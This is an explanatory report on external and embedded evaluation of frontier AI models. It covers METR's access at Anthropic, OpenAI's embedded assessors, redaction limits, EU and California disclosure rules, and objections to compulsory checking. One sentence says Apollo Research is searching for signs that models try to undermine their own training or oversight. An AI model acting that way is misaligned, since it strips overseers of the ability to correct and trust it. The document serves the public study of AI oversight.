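Outside evaluators have often had little time and access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of them had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model also come too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still using the model internally. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began to bring assessors inside their companies.

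On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions. METR may disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether a finding depends on the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

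METR had to use those disclosure rights within three weeks. METR freely gave its overall conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing. But they can't check METR's reasoning, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

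OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. All four can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine their own training or oversight. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo considers essential. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the project closest to a controlled review of a developer's testing, a six-week, on-site review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations.

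Critics told NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that the access falls well short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and the programme itself, but agrees that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

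Conversations with staff are very important for checking human evaluations. A spreadsheet of grades won't show that a manager told the physicians which result the company hoped for, but someone who was present might mention it. This is hypothetical for now, because OpenAI describes the assessments as covering alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which apparently excludes the physicians behind its health scores.

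### What the law asks

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, both from 2025, deal with how developers report evaluations. Chae and colleagues point out that disclosure duties under the EU's AI Act and SB 53 apply mainly to models above a threshold of training computation, 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California.

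The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories report on their models' evaluations and risks to the EU's AI Office, and the public may get only a summary. The Code lists human uplift studies among the possible methods and calls for qualified evaluation teams and, in many cases, independent outside evaluators. Those evaluators should get "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues object that the Code doesn't specify what counts as appropriate. They suggest three levels of access, from querying the model with minimal background information to full access to its internals with comprehensive information.

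SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. A developer may redact trade secrets and material that threatens security, but it has to describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full text for five years, which makes a later check possible in principle.

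Neither text appears to require a developer to report whether its graders were blinded, how often they agreed or how it settled their disagreements. A company could therefore comply with both while reporting only that "experts graded the responses". The health model's claims would probably fall outside both anyway, because these rules address large-scale risks rather than ordinary medical errors.

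### Objections to compulsory reporting and checking

Checking may cost less than developers fear, and the expense is small for a company that trains leading models. At the health model's pay rate and typical grading speed, the original 800 grades took about 80 hours and cost about $10,400. Regrading 210 answers would take about 21 hours and cost about $2,700, plus recruitment and training. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that controlled review takes 40 to 60 hours of panel time per paper.

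Speed is a harder problem, since formal audits already lag behind releases. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. This is honest, but it could leave a fast-moving developer without a valid audit for much of the year. They also suggest examining slow-changing matters periodically and reviewing major releases as they happen. The way graders are recruited, trained and blinded probably changes slowly enough for periodic review, so each release might need only a fresh sample of regraded answers.

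A compulsory checklist can also turn into box-ticking, as Brundage and colleagues warn. A developer could learn which phrases earn credit and write them into every card. Regrading is a good defence against this, particularly if outsiders choose the claim after the report appears, because the developer can't prepare one showpiece evaluation. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors set their own measures instead of just confirming the company's. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the American body that oversees the auditing of public companies.

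Some critics think outside review can do harm by making a company look safer than it is, which they call "safetywashing". In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No", arguing that METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it does accept access and free use of models.

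In its November review, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic, its host, about an important threshold, which is some evidence against the charge. It doesn't answer the point about authority, because Anthropic still decides whether METR stays and what it must redact, and a reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle. Readers should therefore give an outside review more weight if the reviewer has published its terms of access, and less if it only praises the company.

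Showing dangerous material to more people also makes a leak more likely. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits the most sensitive facts about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use code names. Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and logs of who opened which file. They also warn that evaluators who work for several companies could accidentally carry know-how from one company to another. Precautions reduce these risks but do not remove them, and for a few tests the restricted level may be the right one.

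The last objection is that nobody can reject a poor report. Model cards have no editor, and neither the Code nor SB 53 requires a regulator to approve them before release. Brundage and colleagues think buyers could fill part of this gap, and they recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with the strictest ones for fields such as health and defence. A hospital could do the same without understanding language models, by declining to buy the health model until physicians it chose had regraded 200 answers.
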